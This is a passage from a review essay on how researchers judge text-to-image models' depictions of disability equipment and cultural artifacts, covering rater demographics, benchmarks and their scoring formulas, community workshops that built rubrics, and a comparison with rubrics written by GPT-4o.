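Experiments on image safety offer some indirect evidence that raters' backgrounds matter. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a demographically varied pool flagged images that reflected societal biases, while expert raters called the same images safe. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that women gave images higher average harm scores than men did, both for harm to themselves and for harm to others. However, these studies compare people by gender, age and ethnicity, and they measure perceived harm, not knowledge of how an object such as a guide cane should look.

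### Whether guidance can stand in for membership

If insiders are scarce, researchers could teach outsiders what insiders know. Mack and colleagues tested a version of this in their 2026 study, using the four groups of disability stereotypes they had derived from earlier focus groups.

The study recruited 103 people in the United States, of whom 35 identified as disabled and 65 did not. Participants imagined they were preparing a presentation about people with disabilities. They viewed ten images from DALL·E 3, eight with stereotypes and two without, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use each image and how well it represented the person with a disability.

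The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. One group read a page that explained the stereotypes with example images. Another saw comments on each image from GPT-4o mini, prompted to look for the same stereotypes. A third group received both aids, and a fourth received neither. Everyone read a general warning that AI tools make mistakes and then rated the same ten images again with their earlier answers visible.

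The page made people less willing to use stereotyped images. Among those who received only the page, the average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.2. Across the experiment, the page raised the odds of a lower rating by about 85 percent (coefficient −0.62, p = 0.01). Ratings of how well the images represented disabled people also fell, but the effect was just short of statistical significance (−0.48, p = 0.06). Ratings of images without stereotypes barely changed.

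So the page had a clearer effect on what people said they would do than on what they thought of the image. They may have learned which pictures others would object to without finding those pictures any less accurate. Some may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, since they had a chance to revise their answers right after reading a page about stereotypes. The page also lowered people's confidence in their judgments, contrary to the researchers' prediction. That could be a good sign if they had realized how much they did not know.

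The comments from GPT-4o mini had no significant effect on either rating. For 17 of the 50 images, the comments included no stereotypes although the researchers had found at least one. Participants changed their ratings to match these errors more than half the time, so an unreliable aid can make an outside rater less accurate.

Disabled participants tended to give stereotyped images lower scores than nondisabled participants did, both before and after the aids. This is the closest the study comes to comparing insiders with outsiders, but the groups were too small for a statistical test. "Disabled" is also a very broad category. Only one participant was blind or visually impaired and four had a mobility-related disability, so most of the disabled participants were outsiders when they rated images of canes and wheelchairs. One participant with chronic fatigue found it hard to imagine a person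 with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, going out in a full suit, but changed their mind after reading the page.

Guidance worked best when it was about something visible. After reading in the aids that models wrongly put blindfolds on blind people, two participants cut their ratings of such an image from 7 to 1. Another participant, who had seen both aids, still took the blindfold as a sign that the woman was blind. General warnings were less useful for unfamiliar equipment. One nondisabled participant wrote that they were "not familiar enough to say" whether a device on a Deaf person's head looked like a real one. A rubric for that device might have helped by listing the parts to look for.

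Guidance had less effect when people disagreed about what an image was for. Some participants recognized a stereotype but still wanted it because it made the person look disabled. One objected to an image of a man with epilepsy because he looked strong and confident, as if "nothing is wrong with him." Belonging to the group depicted did not resolve such disagreements either. In follow-up interviews, a woman with PTSD kept rewording her prompt until the image showed the anger and stress she knew from experience. The software flagged the results as inviting pity, but she disagreed.

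Insiders can also need guidance, if only to understand the question. *CuRe* (2025) asked people to rate images of artifacts from their own cultures, and a pilot revealed "a vast gulf" in what they took "stereotypical" to mean. The researchers added examples of stereotyped images to the instructions but let raters decide for themselves what was offensive. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* gave raters more guidance, placing three real photographs of each artifact beside the generated image and asking how similar they were in shape, material and other respects. An outsider could probably answer much of that from the photographs alone, if someone who knew the artifact had chosen suitable ones.

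## Large benchmarks of cultural images and where their standards come from

Comparing models across dozens of countries requires hundreds of artifacts, and finding people who know each one well takes time. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring procedure that anyone can run on a new model to compare it with earlier ones. Benchmarks of cultural images cover far more artifacts than a workshop can, but most take their prompts from the web, and some use a language model to define what a correct image looks like.

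### Who chose the items

Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Aesthetics*, built CUBE, an early benchmark covering food, landmarks and art from eight countries. They began with Wikidata, a public database of linked facts that volunteers maintain. Their software started from general entries such as "dish," followed links to more specific ones up to four steps away, and kept the entries that listed a country. The entry for "bread" lists no country, for example, so the software moved on to specific breads and kept filone, which Wikidata assigns to Italy. This produced about 500,000 entries, many of them wrong. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to remove entries that did not seem to fit and add popular artifacts that seemed to be missing, which left about 300,000.

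Only 1,000 of these became prompts for testing whether models can draw a named artifact. The researchers favored artifacts with many Google results for users in the country concerned, although some counts are inflated, such as that of puri, an Indian bread that shares its name with a temple town. People from each culture then removed bad choices, but they had little say over what got onto the list.

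*CuRe* has only 300 artifacts, but they come from 64 countries. It covers six broad areas, such as food and fashion, divided into 32 categories, such as dumplings, hats and bridges. The categories come from Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, where they are sorted by country. *CuRe* leaves a country out of a category if it has fewer than four images there, because each artifact needs four photographs for comparison. This rule excludes the artifacts that are most poorly documented online, which are probably also the ones that models draw worst.

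A third benchmark, CULTIVate, covers activities instead of objects. In *Culture in Action*, Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka (2025) used GPT-4o to extract activities such as greetings, dances, games and funerals from Wikipedia and the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. This produced 576 activities from 16 countries.

Volunteers supplied the items in World Wide Dishes. For *The World Wide Recipe*, Magomere, Ishida and colleagues (2024) chose the subject and wrote the questions, then invited people to name dishes from their own cultures and describe the ingredients, occasion and utensils. Local contacts shared the form through their social networks, and the website worked over slow phone connections. In two months, the project collected 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages.

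The researchers compared their list with *WorldCuisines* (2024), which has 2,414 dishes from Wikipedia and its sister sites, with the highest concentrations in Asia, Europe and North America. They found no match for 462 of their 765 dishes, though different spellings may explain some of these. *WorldCuisines* has ten kinds of Italian stuffed pasta but only one entry for "pottage," illustrated with a potato dish with truffle. In Nigeria, pottage is a whole category of food, and contributors supplied three distinct examples (adalu, úkwà and akìdì).

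Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, explain why such gaps arise. Their framework, which they have not yet used to score any models, draws cultural knowledge from databases, language models and communities. Databases and language models can supply only knowledge that is already digital, and language models also make things up. Communities can add customs that nobody has written down, but collecting these takes far longer. The researchers want to combine the three sources and have people who know the culture check what the language models produce.

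Volunteers are not a balanced sample of a culture either. The World Wide Dishes form was in English, and all the submissions were in English or French. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) reports that six contributors supplied more than 20 percent of the dataset released in June 2024. For some countries, a single contributor may have represented the whole community.

### Who defined a correct image

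Kannen and colleagues test models for *cultural awareness*, the ability to draw a named artifact correctly, and *cultural diversity*, the ability to draw varied examples when the prompt names only a type of thing, such as tourist landmarks.

The standard for awareness was the judgment of three trained raters in each country, who decided whether the object belonged to their country, how well the image matched the description, and how realistic it looked. On a scale from 1 to 5, food images from Google's Imagen 2 averaged 3.4 for matching the description in the United States and 1.9 in Brazil.

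The standard for diversity comes from software, which matches each of eight images to the closest artifact in the large collection and then computes a Vendi score, the effective number of different items in a set. If four images match Italian artifacts and four match Japanese ones, the effective number of countries is 2, which is divided by the number of images to give 0.25. The researchers then multiply this result by a quality score from HPS-v2, a scorer trained on 790,000 human preferences between images.

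Multiplying by the HPS-v2 quality score makes the results hard to interpret. Imagen 2's food images scored 0.59 for country diversity before the multiplication, which means nearly five countries in eight images, and 0.15 after it. The quality scores averaged only 0.21 to 0.34, so even eight images from eight different countries would have scored around 0.3. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from HPS-v2, although the researchers present the low final scores as evidence of poor diversity.

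*CuRe* scores images without reference photographs by measuring how much an image changes when the prompt says more about the object. The researchers reasoned that a model that already knows an object shouldn't need the extra words, so a big change suggests that it doesn't know the object. For example, when they asked models for banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, they got a picture of a bank. Adding "from Ghana" produced a man, and the image looked like food only when the prompt also called banku a type of dumpling.

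They turned this idea into several scorers. The simplest compares images generated from an object's name alone with images generated from its category alone. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 for similarity to the model's generic dumplings, while banku scored 0.49. A second scorer measures how much that similarity rises when the prompt includes the category. A third averages how well the image matches the text of the name and the text of the category or country. The last measures how much the images vary when prompts contain different amounts of information.

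The scorers take little effort to use because nobody has to find photographs or raters. But the simplest one judges banku only against the model's own version of a dumpling, so a model that always drew banku as a generic dumpling would score well. A Ghanaian who saw the image from the longest prompt complained that it looked like a generic dumpling.

Malakouti and colleagues use written lists instead. For each activity, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash propose phrases describing what an image should show, with up to ten each for the background, clothing, objects, actions and arrangement of people. GPT-4o then removes duplicates and errors. Another model, usually InternVL3, lists what it detects in the generated image, and software compares the two lists.

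*Alignment* is the share of the reference phrases that the image covers. *Hallucination* is the share of the phrases from the image that match nothing in the reference list. With $R$ for the reference list, $P$ for the list from the image, and $s(p, r)$ for how similar two phrases are in meaning,

$$\mathrm{ALIGN} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{p \in P} s(p,r) > \tau\right] \qquad \mathrm{HAL} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{r \in R} s(p,r) \le \tau\right]$$

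The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers used real photographs to set the threshold $\tau$, which is 0.52 for InternVL3.

In an invented example, the reference list for eating at home in Iran has four objects: a cloth on the floor, a platter of rice, flatbread and glasses of tea. InternVL3 extracts a plate of rice, flatbread and a dining table from the image. The rice and bread match, but the table doesn't, because its highest similarity score, 0.40 with the cloth, is below the threshold. Two of the four reference phrases have a match, so alignment is 0.50. One of the three phrases from the image has none, so hallucination is 0.33.

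*Exaggeration* measures how much more strongly a country's stereotypes appear in the generated image than in photographs from Google. A language model lists the stereotypes, such as giant domes for Iran, and software calculates the score from the worst one. The overall score, called FAITH, is the average of alignment, 1 minus hallucination, and 1 minus exaggeration. If exaggeration in the example is 0.10, FAITH is 0.69.

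The table is not a mistake, though, because people in Iran may eat at a table or around a cloth on the floor, as Malakouti and colleagues point out. Adding "dining table" to the reference list would raise alignment to 0.60, lower hallucination to 0, and raise FAITH to 0.83 for the same image. (The real scores average five lists, so one phrase has less effect.) Even with a longer list, a good image can score well below 1 for alignment, because few images would show both a table and a cloth on the floor. The best model's average of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that 60 percent of what it drew was wrong.

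*Diversity*, the fourth measure, is separate from FAITH. One version measures how much more of the reference list ten images cover together than a single image does. This gives a model credit for showing the table in one image and the cloth in another.

*Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (2026) measures alignment by giving a model judge the image, the prompt and the name of a country. The judge returns a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means "Exactly as expected for this country." The instructions don't list or describe what to expect, so the standard is whatever the judge has learned about the country.

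### How well the scores match people's judgments

*CuRe* hired three people per artifact through an online platform, chose them by nationality, and gave them almost no guidance on how to judge. It then measured how closely each automatic scorer's ranking of images matched the human ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. On the question "How likely can this image be found in your country?" no scorer exceeded 0.28, including Gemini 2.0 Flash as a model judge. Scorers did better at predicting how similar people would find an image to four real photographs, with correlations of up to about 0.5.

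Part of the problem may be the first question, since a picture of a bank could easily come from Ghana. Images from the model FLUX.1 averaged 2.8 out of 5 on that question and 2.3 on whether they showed the artifact at all.

For CULTIVate, two people with the nationality concerned rated how well each image showed the activity in their country. The study covered 11 countries, with 796 sets of answers. These are the correlations with their ratings:

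| Scorer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | −0.08 |
| CLIPScore | about 0 |
| *CuRe* | 0.10 |
| PickScore | 0.15 |
| InternVL3 as a direct judge | 0.20 |
| FAITH, using InternVL3 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o as a direct judge | 0.48 |
| Another person from the same country | 0.58 |

The abstract of *Culture in Action* (ICLR 2026) claims a correlation 27 percent higher than the baselines. That figure is the difference between 0.20 and 0.47, and it depends on a weak baseline. GPT-4o did just as well without a list. It had also helped write the lists and edited them, so FAITH may work largely by passing GPT-4o's knowledge on to InternVL3.

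The lists still have one big advantage: people can read and correct them. Raters from seven countries marked 90 percent of the phrases as correct, and the lowest figure was 85 percent, for Iran. Only 26 of 378 raters reported that something was missing. I put less weight on this second result, because people reading a long list of plausible phrases can easily overlook what isn't there, and the dining table example shows how much an omission can matter.

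Human ratings are also a limited standard. When two people from the same country rated how exaggerated an image was, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.34. Comparisons between countries are harder still. In CUBE, American raters gave Imagen 2's food images 2.2 for realism and Brazilian raters gave theirs 4.4, although the Americans thought their images matched the descriptions better. Kannen and colleagues suspect that standards of realism differ between cultures. If so, differences between countries' scores may partly reflect differences in how their raters judge realism.

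Volunteers from five African countries and the United States also reviewed images for World Wide Dishes. They judged 83 percent of DALL·E 3's images of American dishes correct, but only 16 percent of those of Nigerian dishes. They also explained the errors, such as food from Cameroon and Nigeria repeatedly shown in rough clay bowls and Algerian dishes shown as vegetables. When Magomere and colleagues used CLIP to measure how strongly images matched words such as "cheap" and "greasy," dishes from Africa and North America both scored badly, so that measure alone would have revealed little of the difference the reviewers saw.

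### Breadth and its costs

Large benchmarks allow comparisons that focus groups could not make. Malakouti and colleagues tested six image generators, and all six scored higher for five countries in the Global North than for eleven in the Global South. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.61 for the northern countries and 0.57 for the southern ones. The gap is small but consistent across the generators. The language models that wrote the lists may be more accurate about some countries than others, but the human raters also gave higher scores to images of the northern countries.

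Benchmarks can also show whether general progress in image generation has improved images of cultural objects. In a public ranking based on visitors' votes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was far enough ahead of the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 to win about 93 percent of the time. The raters for *CuRe* saw a much smaller difference when they judged how likely the images were to come from their countries, giving the newer model an average of 3.0 and the older one 2.7.

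The drawback of this breadth is that nationality becomes a proxy for culture. *CuRe* assigns each artifact to one country, and any three citizens of that country can rate it. By that rule, someone from Tamil Nadu would count as an insider for Kerala's snake boats. Dev and colleagues warn that without a varied group of raters, a model can seem fluent because it meets the expectations of the dominant culture. They see one advantage in written knowledge, since developers can read a norm and decide not to follow it.

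Some communities are not defined by a country. CUBE's software kept only entries that listed a country, so it would presumably have excluded the guide cane and the braille notetaker, even if the benchmark had covered more countries.

Where the web has little material on a culture, the list of items, the image generator and the judge can all have the same gaps. In the tests for *CuRe*, Gemini 2.0 Flash described an image of Chuseok, a Korean festival, as accurate to Chinese culture, and mistook an Iranian site for an Egyptian one. Contributors can add items that a search for popular artifacts might miss. The list used by Magomere and colleagues included maharagwe ya nazi, or kidney beans in coconut milk ("nazi" is Swahili for "coconut"), which is how they discovered that DALL·E would not draw the dish.

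## Workshops that turned community knowledge into rubrics

The focus groups produced complaints but no criteria, and the large benchmarks mostly use criteria that people from the culture saw only after they were written, if at all. Johnson and colleagues tried to develop criteria from community knowledge by asking small groups what an image of one object has to show, then turning the answers into a rubric for that object. Their workshops ran from December 2024 to April 2025 and led to six rubrics with 48 criteria in all.

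### Three communities and six objects

Ten blind or low-vision participants living in the United Kingdom discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker. Nine people from Tamil Nadu in southern India discussed the mridangam and the pallanguzhi, a board game in which two players move shells or seeds around rows of pits. Eight people from neighboring Kerala discussed the Chundan Vallam, a snake boat that crews race at festivals, and the Kasavu sari, an off-white garment with a woven gold border. The researchers chose these communities because members of their team belonged to them. Those members also guided the choice of objects, so participants had no say in which objects the rubrics would cover.

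In Britain, the researchers recruited through two email lists, one of people who had agreed to hear about studies at their institution and one for blind and low vision users of technology. In India, they shared a survey on their own social networks, including WhatsApp. Applicants had to live in India, speak English and have spent at least several years in the state. They also rated their own familiarity with the objects.

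These rules produced different kinds of experts. The British participants could judge canes and notetakers from using them. Participants in India only had to be familiar with the objects, and did not need to play the mridangam or to have rowed a snake boat. The rubric for each Indian object is based on one conversation among four or five people.

The researchers also set pay by location. British participants received £75 for a session of 45 to 90 minutes, while Indian participants received a voucher for 500 rupees, then worth less than £5, for a two-hour session. The British payment was more than fifteen times the Indian one, a larger gap than the difference in prices between the two countries.

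### Showing images to people who cannot see them

The researchers wrote alt text, a verbal description of each image, which the facilitator read aloud so that blind participants could examine the images. A blind member of the team designed a template so that every description covered the same features. For canes, these always included shape, material and color. One cane was light grey metal with two bands of red tape, a straight grip, a wrist strap and a marshmallow-shaped tip. Another had a dark shaft bent at a right angle and no visible handle.

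Each session had one blind participant, who brought a partner. Most partners were friends, and the others were parents, children or siblings. All were sighted except one visually impaired friend, who counts as the tenth participant. The partner could answer questions about what the picture showed, and the blind participant was the authority on how the object worked and how it should look.

The descriptions made the images accessible, but they included only some of the details. People who hear about the handle and tip of one cane after another are likely to think about handles and tips, and both feature in the finished rubric. The selection was probably sensible, because a blind person had chosen what to describe and participants could ask their partners about anything else.

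The descriptions left out the background, and the facilitator asked the pairs to judge only the object, so the cane rubric has no criterion for how a person holds the cane. An image of a man leaning his whole weight on a guide cane would pass if the cane itself were drawn perfectly. The Indian groups saw objects in scenes, such as boats on a river, and often commented on the surroundings. Their rubrics cover what the crew wear and which way the rowers face.

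### What participants did

The researchers generated the images in advance with DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 so they could remove repetitive ones and reduce the chance that participants would see something offensive. For the British sessions, they added real photographs, some from the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB). A photograph of a notetaker with a correct keyboard was easier to find than to generate, and the photographs also provided borderline cases to discuss.

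The Indian objects were harder to generate. When the researchers entered "A photo of a Chundan Vallam," Stable Diffusion 3 produced images of food and buildings. DALL·E 3 did better because it rewrites short prompts as long English descriptions, so the researchers gave those descriptions to Stable Diffusion as well. But one described a snake boat with "intricate carvings," while under the finished rubrics the bow should be plain. Another described a Kasavu sari "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table," while under the rubrics its pleats and drape should be visible. Some of the faults that participants noticed may therefore have come from DALL·E 3's rewriting, and a better prompt might have avoided them.

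Every workshop began with an imaginary client, which in Britain was a media company that supplies pictures for slide decks and in India was a company considering AI images for a tourism advertisement. The facilitator presented one image at a time and asked whether the client could show it, and why. British participants discussed five or ten images of each object and chose between "can be shown" and "can never be shown." Indian participants discussed sixteen images and could also answer "needs improvement." They typed their ratings into the chat before discussing them. Rating first limits how much the most talkative person can sway the others, although anyone who typed late could read the earlier answers.

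In the second activity, participants moved from single images to general rules. The facilitator asked British participants to list the most important things an image of the object must show, then asked which of these could vary and which mattered most. In the less direct script for the Indian groups, participants ranked four groups of similar images from best to worst, then searched the web for varieties of the object that the models had missed.

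Asking about variation helps keep a rubric from accepting only one familiar version of an object. The pallanguzhi rubric, for example, allows a rectangular or fish-shaped board with two or three rows of pits.

### From remarks to criteria

After the workshops, Johnson and colleagues sorted participants' comments into criteria (the visible features that influenced their decisions) and justifications (their reasons). For example, participants from Tamil Nadu pointed to the leather straps along the body of a mridangam and explained that players need them to tune the drum. The straps became a criterion, and the explanation helped the researchers decide which theme to put it under.

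Recording the reason for each criterion is useful because the criterion can be narrower than the reason. Some newer mridangams have nuts and bolts instead of straps, and players can tune these too. An image of one would fail a criterion that requires straps, although it would satisfy the people who said that a drum must be tunable.

The researchers then removed features that participants consistently thought less essential and criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as the one about red tape on canes. People can know what the tape signals and still disagree about whether a picture of a guide cane in general should include it. Each finished rubric has five to ten criteria.

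Removing disputed criteria makes a rubric more lenient, since no image can fail on those points. The requirement that an image meet every remaining criterion makes it stricter, especially when the list is long. If an image has probability $p$ of meeting each of $n$ criteria, and the criteria are independent of one another, it passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^{\,n}$$

If an image meets each criterion independently with probability $p = 0.9$, a sari image, which has five criteria, would pass 59 percent of the time, and a snake boat image, which has ten, would pass 35 percent of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the calculation shows why a lower pass rate for boats does not necessarily mean that models draw boats worse than saris. A model could also raise its boat score by drawing empty boats, because six of the ten criteria concern the crew and count as met if the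 picture has no crew.

### Two canes

The table applies the guide cane rubric to two invented images. One shows a straight white metal cane about five feet long, with four wide red bands, a black grip and a round tip. The other is a crisp picture of a man in dark glasses holding a varnished brown stick about three feet long, with a curved handle and a rubber tip.

| Criterion | Banded white cane | Brown stick |
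|---|---|---|
| *A blind person can use it* | | |
| The cane is not deformed | Yes | Yes |
| The handle does not curve | Yes | No |
| It is a long stick, about five feet | Yes | No |
| Some of the body is white | Yes | No |
| There is a tip at the bottom | Yes | Yes |
| *It does not look like an object used mainly by sighted people* | | |
| It is not a wooden walking stick | Yes | No |
| It has no decorative stripes, like a candy cane | Depends on the grader | Yes |

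The brown stick fails four criteria, so it scores 0. The man's dark glasses don't affect the score because the rubric covers only the cane.

The grade for the other image depends on the word "decorative." According to RNIB's *Let's hear it for the white cane* (2025), alternating red and white stripes have the same meaning as red tape. A grader who knows this would treat the stripes as a signal and pass the image, while one who thinks they are decorative would fail it. The criterion on stripes can therefore revive the dispute over tape without anyone noticing.

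### Could it be used?

Johnson and colleagues compared the reasons people gave and found two standards in all three communities. One was *functionality*, or whether the pictured object could plausibly do its job. For example, blind participants considered how they would hold a pictured cane and whether they could read the braille on a notetaker with their fingers.

The notetaker rubric, for example, requires raised dots arranged in braille cells, which are small blocks with two columns and three or four rows. Readers recognize each character by which dots in its cell are raised. One device in the workshops had metal dots scattered irregularly across two rows. A sighted person might take them for braille, but they are unreadable because a cell needs at least three rows.

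The criterion for a braille keyboard calls for three or four keys on each side of a space bar. Each key beside the space bar makes one dot of a braille cell, and the user presses several at once to write a character. A cell with three rows needs six keys, and a cell with four rows needs eight. Someone who types on an ordinary keyboard might find a picture with five keys on each side just as convincing.

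Several mridangam criteria concern features that affect the drum's sound. The rubric requires one end to be slightly larger than the other because the larger head produces bass notes and the smaller one higher notes. The straps hold the heads under tension. The black disc is a layer of hardened paste, made with rice flour and iron oxide, that gives the drum its metallic tone. Someone who thought the disc was decoration might not notice if an image left it out.

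The pallanguzhi criteria come from how players handle the pieces. A player picks up all the pieces in one pit and drops them one at a time into the pits that follow, so the pieces have to be large enough to handle individually and each pit has to hold several. The rubric includes both requirements, along with more obvious ones about the shape of the board.

Kerala participants described the snake boat as narrow and pointed, a shape that helps it perform in a race. They also wanted the rowers seated in pairs, each with a single long paddle angled down toward the water. An image could show an attractive boat with the right number of rowers and still fail because their paddles wouldn't reach the water.

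The sari is the least mechanical of the six objects, and its only functionality criterion is that the picture should clearly show the pleats and drape.

### The wrong object in its place

The other standard was *recognizability*, which means that the picture keeps the features that distinguish the object from related objects with a different cultural meaning. Each rubric includes at least one criterion that names the likely impostors:

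| Object | What the rubric says it must not resemble |
|---|---|
| Guide cane | Wooden walking stick, candy cane |
| Braille notetaker | Laptop or calculator with a screen, typewriter, pen and paper |
| Mridangam | Tabla, dhol and other drums |
| Pallanguzhi | Monopoly, tic-tac-toe and other board games |
| Chundan Vallam | Kerala houseboat, Chinese dragon boat, long-tailed Thai boat, ferry |
| Kasavu sari | Tablecloth, curtains, or the *mundu*, a cloth worn around the waist |

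Most of these substitutes are better known outside the community than the objects they replace. A model asked for a notetaker might draw a hand with a pen above a page of ink dots, which reflects how sighted people take notes. Models also drew pallanguzhi boards that looked like checkers. The same thing seems to happen within India with drums, since the tabla belongs to northern classical music and the mridangam to southern. South Asian focus groups had described a similar pattern, in which models replaced the clothes and scripts of a smaller culture with those of a larger one.

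The models were probably trained on far more pictures of the objects they drew by mistake. Massiceti and colleagues found that the captions used to train CLIP mentioned everyday objects far more often than assistive ones. But the workshops did not test this explanation, and some faults did not involve substituting one object for another. One generated cane had two parallel sticks coming out of a single handle, unlike any object in common use.

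Participants objected to these substitutions for reasons beyond inaccuracy. Blind participants were disappointed that a walking stick, which they associated with sighted people, had replaced something specific to blind people's lives. A Kerala participant said of the Kasavu sari, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree." An ordinary sari is wearable, so judging by functionality alone would not exclude it.

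The two standards can also conflict. A purple cane works as well as a white one, but strangers may not realize that the person holding it is blind.

### Facts and wishes

Some criteria describe what an object has to be like, while others describe which of several real versions people want the public to see. One way to tell them apart is to check whether a photograph of a genuine object could fail. No photograph of working braille would fail the criterion on cells, so that criterion describes a fact about braille. Many photographs of genuine canes would fail the cane rubric, so at least some of its criteria describe which canes people want shown.

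According to RNIB, cane users in the UK can choose one or more colors and can have a wooden or curved handle. RNIB's product catalogue, *Braille and mobility solutions*, offers shafts in pink, green, gold, purple and black, among other colors. A picture of a real all-purple cane would therefore fail the rubric. The criteria on color and handles reflect how participants wanted canes to be shown. That preference was reasonable because the facilitator had asked which pictures a company should show to people making slides, and those people are least likely to mistake a white cane with a straight handle for a walking stick.

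The researchers' example of a wish concerns notetakers, which commonly have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard. Blind participants consistently preferred to see the braille keyboard because it draws attention to touch and fits their campaigns for more public investment in accessible technology. Johnson and colleagues conclude that communities would still have choices to make even if a language model could describe an object completely.

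That argument is convincing, but the rubric does not reflect the wish, because its keyboard criterion accepts either kind. A model that always drew QWERTY keyboards could get full marks, and the developer would never learn that blind people had hoped for braille ones. Requiring a braille keyboard, however, would label accurate pictures of many people's devices inappropriate. A separate score for preferences would avoid both problems by showing developers how often a model draws a notetaker accurately and how often those accurate drawings show the kind that participants wanted.

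What participants want from an image also depends on its purpose. The snake boat rubric requires the rowers to dress alike, typically in a white mundu with no shirt. Participants were imagining a tourism advertisement, for which traditional clothes are an obvious choice. They might have insisted less on this clothing if the image had been for a newspaper report on last week's race.

### Criteria that look mistaken

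A few criteria seem to be mistakes. The cane rubric specifies a stick about five feet (152 centimeters) long. RNIB describes guide canes as shorter than long canes, the more common type that users sweep ahead of them, and its catalogue lists guide canes of 85 to 115 centimeters. Even the popular long canes listed there reach only 135 centimeters. A grader who measured the cane against the person holding it would therefore fail a correct image. The mistake probably comes from the name. A blind member of the team treated "guide cane" and "white cane" as the same thing in a description that the researchers used as a prompt, and participants may have been picturing long canes.

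The mridangam rubric requires a black disc on both drumheads, but only the smaller head has a permanent one. Players traditionally put a spot of semolina paste on the larger head shortly before a performance to lower its pitch. A photograph that clearly showed the larger head of a real mridangam could therefore fail the rubric.

The snake boat rubric may have the front and back of the boat reversed. It gives the stern a straight, pointed tip, but Kerala Tourism, the state's tourism department, translates "Chundan Vallam" as "beaked boat" and explains that the beak is the pointed prow. The rubric requires someone to stand at the bow or in the center. Participants identified this figure as the *Amarakaran*, who steers, but Kerala Tourism places six such helmsmen at the stern. *Amaram* means "stern," according to Village Square's *Traditional snake boat race in Kerala waters*. The rubric also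 has the rowers face the stern, although paddlers normally face the direction of travel.

A mix-up of the two English words would explain all three oddities, but not a fourth criterion, the plain wooden bow, which suits the real prow well enough. A participant could have made the mistake, since everyone was speaking English about an object with a Malayalam vocabulary, or the researchers could have made it when they wrote up the discussion. A photograph of a real race might still meet the criterion on standing, because Kerala Tourism also describes two men in the middle who beat time with poles, but it would probably fail the criteria on the stern and the rowers.

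Despite these errors, the rubrics contain knowledge from the workshops about tuning, touch and paddling that an outsider would be unlikely to supply. But people who know an object well can still make mistakes when listing its features, especially when only four people discussed the list and the researchers wrote the final wording. Showing each draft to a boat builder, a drummer or a cane instructor would have been an easy way to catch them.

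### Comparing the rubrics with participants' votes

Johnson and colleagues checked whether the rubrics reflected what participants wanted. The researchers who had led the workshops applied the rubrics by hand to the images from the first workshop activity, then compared the results with the participants' majority vote on each image. If a feature was cropped out of a picture, they treated the criterion as met. The rubric and the majority agreed on more than 80 percent of the images. Participants had disagreed with one another on 33 percent of the images.

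The published percentages correspond to the counts below. The last column gives the agreement someone would get by failing every image without looking.

| Object | Images | Accepted by majority | Passed rubric | Agreement | Agreement if all failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 10 | 2 | 3 | 90% | 80% |
| Braille notetaker | 10 | 3 | 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Pallanguzhi | 16 | 5 | 4 | 81% | 69% |
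| Mridangam | 16 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 16 | 4 | 1 | 81% | 75% |
| Kasavu sari | 16 | 8 | 5 | 81% | 50% |

The mridangam result is no evidence that the rubric can tell acceptable images from unacceptable ones. Participants rejected fourteen of the sixteen images and none passed the rubric, so a rubric that rejected every image would have reached the same 88 percent agreement. The images came from DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3, and the versions of these models in the researchers' later test never drew the black disc. If the workshop images also lacked it, none could have passed.

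Across all six objects, the rubrics matched the majority 85 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for failing every image. Nearly half of that improvement comes from the sari, the only object for which participants accepted as many images as they rejected.

The rubrics err mostly by failing images that participants accepted. Of the 60 images that participants rejected, 58 failed the rubric, but so did 11 of the 24 that they accepted. A company that used these rubrics to filter its image library would exclude nearly all the images that participants disliked, but also almost half of those that participants were willing to show.

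Part of this strictness comes from the researchers' decision to count "needs improvement" votes as acceptance. If most of a group said that a drum needed improvement because it had no black disc, the image would count as accepted but fail the rubric for that same fault. Counting "needs improvement" as rejection might have brought the rubrics' results closer to the groups' votes, but it would also have left even fewer accepted images to test the rubrics on.

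The comparison is also circular, because participants' reactions to these images had supplied the criteria, making some agreement almost guaranteed. The people applying the rubrics had also written them and heard the discussions, so they could fill in whatever the wording left out. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that new images and new participants would make a better test. They present the result as a sign that researchers can turn open-ended discussion into visible criteria that largely reproduce the group's judgments. The evidence supports that for the sari and for the two assistive devices, though with only ten images for each device. It is weak for the snake boat, where only one of the four accepted images passed.

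The majority vote is an unreliable standard for some objects. The four people who discussed the pallanguzhi were divided over ten of its sixteen images, compared with only two for the snake boat. The researchers counted a tie as a rejection, so they labeled a picture inappropriate even if two of the four were willing to show it.

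## Criteria written by a language model compared with criteria from the community

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, and AI companies often use one for this. If its criteria were as good as those from the workshops, there would be much less reason to hold workshops. To compare the two, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for each of their six objects.

The researchers told GPT-4o to write true-or-false statements about the most important visual features that a culturally appropriate picture should have or lack. They gave it a short request containing the object's name, such as "A photo of a guide cane," but no pictures or background. GPT-4o produced 33 criteria, compared with 48 in the community-informed rubrics. The paper's first author reviewed GPT-4o's criteria with team members from the communities and noted what was wrong, vague or missing.

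### The six rubrics

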